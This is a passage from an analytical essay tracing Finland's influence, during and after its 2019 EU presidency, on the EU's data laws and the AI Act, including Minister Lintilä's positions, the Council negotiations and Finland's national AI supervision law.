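The presidency's case for ethical AI as a competitive advantage assumes that people and companies use more AI and share more data when they trust it, that ethical safeguards increase this trust, and that the resulting gain exceeds the cost of the safeguards. The September report states the conclusion but gives no evidence for any of these assumptions.

The link between trust and use is strong in some cases. England's care.data programme, which was to collect patient records from family doctors for research and planning, collapsed in 2016 after more than a million people opted out. The link looks weaker for everyday AI. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% said they used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. However, people who distrust AI may still avoid using it for important things, such as managing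 diabetes.

Safeguards can raise trust, but adding more does not always raise it further. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec varied how much students in an online course were told about the algorithm that calculated their grades. Students whose grades were lower than they expected trusted the system less, unless they got an explanation of the procedure. Giving them more detail, including the raw scores, removed the benefit. A company that wants trust therefore has reason to explain its system, but not necessarily in full.

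Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the EU's expert group, made the charge of "ethics washing" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. He wrote that industry representatives and others in the group had the red lines watered down to "critical concerns". According to Metzinger, the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had asked him to drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia president, had also led the steering group of the Finnish AI programme that Lintilä set up.

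Metzinger feared that companies would use ethical debate to look responsible and delay real regulation. If he was right, the premise about safeguards is flawed, because companies can gain trust without providing them, and a firm that cares about trust only for commercial reasons will choose the cheapest way to get it. The September report was vulnerable to this problem because it relied on incentives and guidance. Metzinger still considered the expert group's guidelines the best available anywhere at the time.

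The hardest premise to test is that the benefits outweigh the harm. The best evidence of harm comes from the GDPR, which the presidency called a cornerstone of the human-centric data economy. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They found that the regulation led about a third of these apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps surely had little value, and the study does not put a value on the privacy people gained, but losses of this size are hard to dismiss.

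Even a net gain would not automatically give Europe a competitive edge. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so American firms must meet the same standard there. European firms would gain an edge only if they met it more cheaply or if customers elsewhere paid extra for it.

The premises also conflict. Stronger safeguards give people more reason to trust a system, but they also cost more. CCIA, for example, agreed with everything under "trust" in its response, but wanted the companies involved to decide how much detail to give when they sell algorithms to each other or to governments. The trust argument supports some safeguards, especially in areas like health, where people can refuse to take part, but it is a poor basis for deciding how strict those safeguards should be. The better reason to protect people from bad automated decisions is that such decisions can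 hurt them, whether or not protection is profitable.

### The Data Governance Act and the Data Act

The link to later law is clearer for the data principles than for the passage on machine decisions. In November 2020 the Commission proposed the Data Governance Act, which sets rules for organisations that help others share data. The Finnish government (Statsrådet, 2021) told parliament that the Commission had continued to work towards the goals of the Finnish principles and had said it drew on Finnish experience, including MyData and Findata, an authority that issues permits for using health data in research. This is Finland's own account of its influence, but the Act does resemble the principles, which called for intermediaries to manage data on people's behalf. The Act requires such intermediaries to notify an authority, stay neutral and not use the data they handle for their own purposes.

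The Act, which has applied since September 2023, also lets non-profit organisations register to collect data that people donate for the public good. It adopted the idea of trusted intermediaries but not access by default, since it does not require anyone to share data.

The Data Act, which Engdahl had expected in February 2020 to strengthen "individuals' right over their data", went further. Since 12 September 2025, it has let people and companies that use connected products, from cars to farm machinery, obtain the data those products generate and have it sent to another company. Manufacturers required to share data with another business must do so on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, a phrase CCIA had opposed, though the law also protects trade secrets. It makes switching between cloud providers easier and lets public bodies demand privately held data in exceptional situations.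 The Act set 12 September 2026 as the date from which new connected products must be designed to make their data accessible to users.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying both laws by merging the Data Governance Act into the Data Act. The proposal would make the regime for data intermediaries voluntary and limit public bodies' demands for company data to public emergencies. The Parliament and the Council must agree to the changes.

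Under the Data Act, the woman with diabetes can ask the manufacturer of her sensor to send its readings to the new app. Her medical records fall under a separate regulation on health data, adopted in 2025, whose main duties start to apply in 2029. Neither law requires the app to explain its warnings.

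## From the presidency to the White Paper and the AI Act

On 16 July 2019, two weeks into Finland's presidency, the German politician Ursula von der Leyen asked the European Parliament to elect her president of the Commission. In her programme, she promised to propose legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office, which began that December. Finland had not yet published its September report or its data principles, so neither can have prompted the promise.

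Von der Leyen took office on 1 December 2019 and missed her own deadline for proposing AI legislation. On 19 February 2020, her 81st day, the Commission published the White Paper on AI, which was a consultation document rather than a bill. *Final analysis of the EU Whitepaper on AI*, by ALLAI, a Dutch group that promotes responsible AI, called the White Paper a good first step and predicted legislation in early 2021. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, roughly when the paper had predicted.

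### The White Paper's two-part test

The European Commission's *Valkoinen kirja tekoälystä*, the Finnish edition of the White Paper, begins with what AI could do for medicine, farming and the climate. It then lists risks, including opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal use. The Commission suggested mandatory requirements only for high-risk AI.

A system would normally count as high-risk only if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health care or transport, and the particular use also made such risks likely. Software that schedules hospital appointments would meet the first condition but not the second, because a fault in it would rarely hurt anyone. The Commission foresaw a few exceptions that would be high-risk in any sector, such as AI for recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance,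 for instance by their faces).

The requirements could cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, according to slides by an official in Lintilä's ministry (Räsänen, 2020, *Tekoälyn valkoinen kirja ja katsaus Suomen tekoälytoimiin*). Most of these came from the expert group's voluntary 2019 guidelines. The White Paper's main contribution was to propose making them compulsory for some systems. It left out the guidelines' requirement on societal and environmental well-being.

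### Finland's reply

Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, presented the plans to the Competitiveness Council on 27 February. Chronicle.lu (2020) reported that he wanted several months of debate to establish where Europe needed regulation and where voluntary measures such as codes of conduct would be enough. Luxembourg's economy minister, Franz Fayot, supported him.

Lintilä represented Finland, but his published comments before the meeting were about climate policy and keeping EU research programmes open to scientists from other parts of the world, though he did call for using digital technology to cut emissions. He also planned a separate meeting with Breton, according to The Nomad Today's *Mika Lintilä to discuss the European Green Deal and single market* (2020), which doesn't state the topic. They may well have discussed AI, since Breton was responsible for AI policy.

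Finland set out its position in April, in a memo that also covered the Commission's digital and data strategies. The transport and communications ministry wrote the memo, and Timo Harakka, who had moved to that ministry in December, signed the cover letter. The memo is therefore evidence of the government's position, not of Lintilä's personal views.

In Liikenne- ja viestintäministeriö's memo *Komission tiedonanto Euroopan digitaalisesta tulevaisuudesta* (2020), Finland supported a human-centric approach and agreed that any new rules should depend on risk. But it wanted the Commission to show a real need for them first, and to update existing laws before writing new ones. It also stressed self-regulation. Its most specific objection was to listing all high-risk sectors in advance, and it wanted neutral criteria for judging risk instead.

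Finland's reply to the consultation took the same position. Räsänen summarised it as strong support for spending on skills, research and investment, but with plenty of conditions for any new regulation. Finland favoured voluntary certification. It agreed that providers should ensure in advance that their systems were safe and reliable, but thought existing mechanisms could mostly handle this. It conditionally supported facial recognition in public places. It did not answer the section on safety and liability, which asked, among other things, who should pay when an AI product causes harm.

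### The D9+ meeting and the paper of October 2020

Lintilä made his clearest statement on AI policy from this period before the D9+, an informal group of digitally advanced EU states, held a video conference on 22 June 2020. He said that international competition required "a responsible environment where people-oriented innovations and investments can be made", as quoted in The Nomad Today's *Digitally advanced EU states to discuss use of artificial intelligence* (2020). In February 2019 he had argued for AI without mentioning ethics. By 2020 he had adopted some of the presidency's vocabulary, although his purpose was still investment and innovation. The statement leaves open whether such an environment needs new laws.

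He also signed the group's declaration, in which the ten governments warned that some uses of AI "can pose serious risks for individuals and society" (D9+, 2020). They wanted a single European market for AI and a "clear, operable and futureproof framework" based on risk, and they promised to work out a joint position with other member states.

Denmark and 13 other member states set out that position in October in *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, a paper subtitled "Two sides of the same coin". All ten D9+ countries signed it, along with France, Latvia, Portugal and Spain. Lintilä signed for Finland.

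The fourteen governments accepted that Europe might need a new law, but only for serious risks that existing laws did not cover. They wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". For everything else they preferred soft law, meaning self-regulation, technical standards and a voluntary European label to show buyers which systems they could trust. They expected the label to reward companies for doing more than the law required.

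They also rejected the White Paper's two-part test. In their view, judging risk by sector and use alone would put too many systems in the high-risk category and treat a changing technology as fixed. They wanted regulators to consider how bad the harm could be and how likely it was.

A test based on sectors could miss a dangerous system in a sector that nobody had thought to list. But a company can check whether its product is on a list, whereas an assessment of severity and probability leaves room for argument, particularly for a new product with no record of accidents. Finland wanted both flexible criteria and legal certainty for small firms, which are hard to reconcile.

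A more basic weakness of the voluntary label is that the companies most likely to apply are those that already take care. A firm selling a biased recruitment tool would have little reason to submit it for inspection, and the job applicants it rejects do not choose which tool an employer buys. A label could help careful companies find customers, but it could not replace binding rules where the person at risk is not the buyer.

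Lintilä kept working to get companies to use AI. On 13 November 2020 he appointed a steering group under Jussi Herlin to prepare a programme for this, called AI 4.0, according to Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *Tekoäly 4.0 -ohjelma* (2021), an interim report from his ministry. The programme was meant to address Finland's relatively low digital investment and the slow renewal of its smaller firms.

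### The AI Act proposal and Lintilä's letter

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 dropped the two-part test and sorted AI by intended use into four risk levels. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk uses. Some other systems, such as chatbots, only had to make clear that people were dealing with a machine, and most AI faced no new duties.

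A system would be high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed outside inspection, or if it had a use listed in an annex, such as selecting job applicants, judging creditworthiness or deciding who gets public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks throughout each system's life, use suitable data, keep logs, write clear instructions and make sure a person could stop the system. The largest fines would be €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

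On 27 May 2021, Lintilä signed the Finnish government's letter to parliament (Valtioneuvosto, 2021) on the proposal. Officials from two ministries wrote the accompanying memo, and the government's committee on EU affairs discussed a draft before he signed. Like the D9+ declaration and the October paper, the letter is an agreed text. None of the three contains a personal statement by Lintilä about the Act or deals with catastrophic risks such as humans losing control of advanced AI.

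The government supported the proposal's aims and its risk-based approach. Most of its demands were about making the rules clearer and narrower:

- The definition of AI had to be more precise. The government also wanted to know whether the rules would apply to a whole computer system or only to the part that used AI.
- The law had to state when a system that only assists a human decision-maker counts as high-risk.
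- The police had to be able to use real-time biometric identification in public places under strict conditions.
- National security needed an exemption like the one for military AI.
- The Commission's powers to change the rules later had to be limited and well justified.
- Compliance could not become too high a barrier for companies, especially small ones.

The government also wanted to protect the rights of workers and job applicants when employers use AI, and to prevent discrimination.

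It worried about definitions because of cases like Kela's chatbot. The chatbot at Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, used machine learning to understand questions and told people how to apply for benefits. Deciding who gets benefits was a high-risk use, but it was unclear whether the rules would also cover a chatbot that only gave advice about applying.

The letter repeats the Commission's estimate that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of its price. Human oversight would add €5,000 to €8,000 a year, and compliance checks another €3,000 to €7,500. Finland's concern about the burden on companies was reasonable, but it had made no estimate of its own.

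The Finnish parliament's Constitutional Law Committee held that the AI Act would affect society too deeply to be treated only as a law on product safety. It also considered the Act's consequences for fundamental rights very significant.

### Finland and the Council's position of December 2022

Finland's position became more specific during the negotiations. In October 2022 the economic affairs ministry (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö) sent parliament a follow-up, *U-jatkokirje* (2022). Ministry officials Ilona Lundström and Maria Hauptmann signed the cover letter, although Lintilä was still the minister.

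The main demand was to exclude rule-based automation, meaning software that applies human-written rules without changing them or using discretion. An example would be a program that grants child benefit to every family whose child lives in Finland and is under a certain age. The exclusion mattered to Finland because its government had proposed a law in September allowing public authorities to automate such decisions. A broad EU definition of AI could have brought those systems under the Act.

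Finland was also wary of new rules for general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, such as answering questions, translating and generating images. France had added such rules to the draft during its presidency in the first half of 2022. Finland wanted any duties to be proportionate and pointed out that nobody had assessed their economic effects at EU level. A month before the release of ChatGPT, it asked negotiators to clarify who would be responsible when one company built a high-risk product on another company's general-purpose system.

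Czechia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2022, narrowed the definition of AI in the draft AI Act, and the draft's preamble excluded rule-based automation. It also added conditions that a system on the high-risk list had to meet before the strict rules applied. Finland accepted the compromise, and the Council adopted it as its negotiating position on 6 December 2022 (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö, *U-jatkokirje*, 2023).

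The Parliament wanted a more open definition of AI, not tied to particular techniques, as slides by Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö (2024) show. It also wanted a longer high-risk list. In September 2023 Finland asked for a final text as close as possible to the Council's position. By then Lintilä had left office and Petteri Orpo's new government was in charge.

### What Finland got

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table compares some of Finland's demands with the adopted text.

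| Finland's demand | Adopted AI Act |
|---|---|
| Exclude rule-based automation (2022) | The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people |
| Clarify the status of assistive systems (2021) | Exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people |
| Allow real-time biometric identification under strict conditions (2021) | Bans police use in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and terrorist threats |
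| Exempt national security (2021) | Exempts it, along with military and defence uses |
| Limit the Commission's powers (2021) | Drops the list of AI techniques it could have changed, but lets it add high-risk uses in listed areas |
| Keep duties on general-purpose AI proportionate (2022) | Sets documentation and copyright duties, with extra ones for models that pose systemic risk |
| Leave room for national rules on sanctions for public authorities (2021) | Lets each country decide how far it fines them |

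Finland did well on most of these points, but less well than it appears from the table. The Commission's original proposal already contained exceptions for biometric identification, so Finland mainly had to defend them. "Proportionate" is too vague a demand to check against the final text. The general-purpose rules went well beyond anything in the 2021 proposal, and Finland had been reluctant during negotiations to extend the Act's scope.

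The EU kept the voluntary approach of October 2020 only for lower-risk AI, where the Act encourages codes of conduct. For high-risk uses, it chose binding requirements and fines. It also kept a list of high-risk uses but exempted less important tasks, which partly met Finland's wish for a flexible assessment.

The Act would probably help the woman with diabetes in the earlier example. An app that decides when to warn her is likely to be a medical device that needs outside inspection, and its AI would then be high-risk. The developer would have to use representative data, keep logs and design the app for human oversight. But the Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions covers uses on the high-risk list, not medical devices, so she still could not use it to find out why the app had failed to warn her.

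### Later dates and Finnish supervision

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They also agreed to ban AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

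Finland's law on supervising certain AI systems took effect on 1 January 2026. It divides the work among existing authorities, with Traficom, the transport and communications agency, as the central contact point. Teknologiateollisuus, the association of Finnish technology companies, had supported this model in its *Lausunto* (2025). It called the model the best of the available options because no established system for supervising AI existed and Finland could build on the authorities that already inspected products.

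Dividing AI supervision among existing authorities makes sense only if they can hire or share people who know how to examine machine-learning models. In the 2021 letter Lintilä signed, the government warned that most of Finland's product inspectors lacked the skills to supervise AI and would need more resources. An inspector who knows medical devices may understand what can go wrong in a hospital better than a new AI agency would, but still needs help to examine the software.

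The government also prepared a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new AI under official supervision for a limited time. Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö (2025) asked for comments on the draft bill by 2 June that year. Valtioneuvosto's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi* would have Traficom set up and run the sandbox. In his letter, Lintilä had supported sandboxes to help small firms, provided that the law treated companies equally and clearly defined any exceptions.

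Orpo's government continues the same general policy in its programme. It aims for EU rules on AI that are balanced, enable new uses and suit Finland, with as little additional national regulation as possible. It also wants more AI in public administration.

### Did the presidency influence the AI Act?

There is little evidence that Finland's presidency influenced the AI Act, and most of it is shared wording. In September 2019 the presidency described trust as a "competitive edge". A year later, Denmark and 13 other member states called trustworthy AI a "competitive advantage", and the 2021 proposal for the Act again combined trust, human-centric AI and competitiveness. Finland helped keep these ideas in circulation, but ministers and the EU's expert group had used similar language before its presidency began.

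The presidency tried to take its data principles to EU leaders. It planned to use the responses to its consultation to draft conclusions for their meeting on 12 and 13 December 2019, Agence Europe reported. The leaders' conclusions covered the climate, the EU budget and foreign affairs, but not the principles.

Finland's government did not claim credit for the AI Act either. In the background section of the 2021 letter, it traced the proposal to the White Paper and also mentioned the expert group, the 2018 plan and requests from EU leaders, but not the presidency. This omission would mean little on its own, but in the same year the government did claim influence on the Data Governance Act. It would probably have done the same for the AI Act if it had seen a good case for it.

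Finland had a better chance of influencing the Act during the negotiations of 2021 and 2022, when there was a draft to change. The most promising example is rule-based automation, which Finland had a specific national interest in excluding. Finland argued for the exclusion, which appears in both the Council's position and the final preamble. Other governments may have wanted it too, so this does not prove that Finland caused it. But it is a more plausible case of Finnish influence than anything from the presidency, and it happened while Lintilä headed the ministry responsible for Finland's position.
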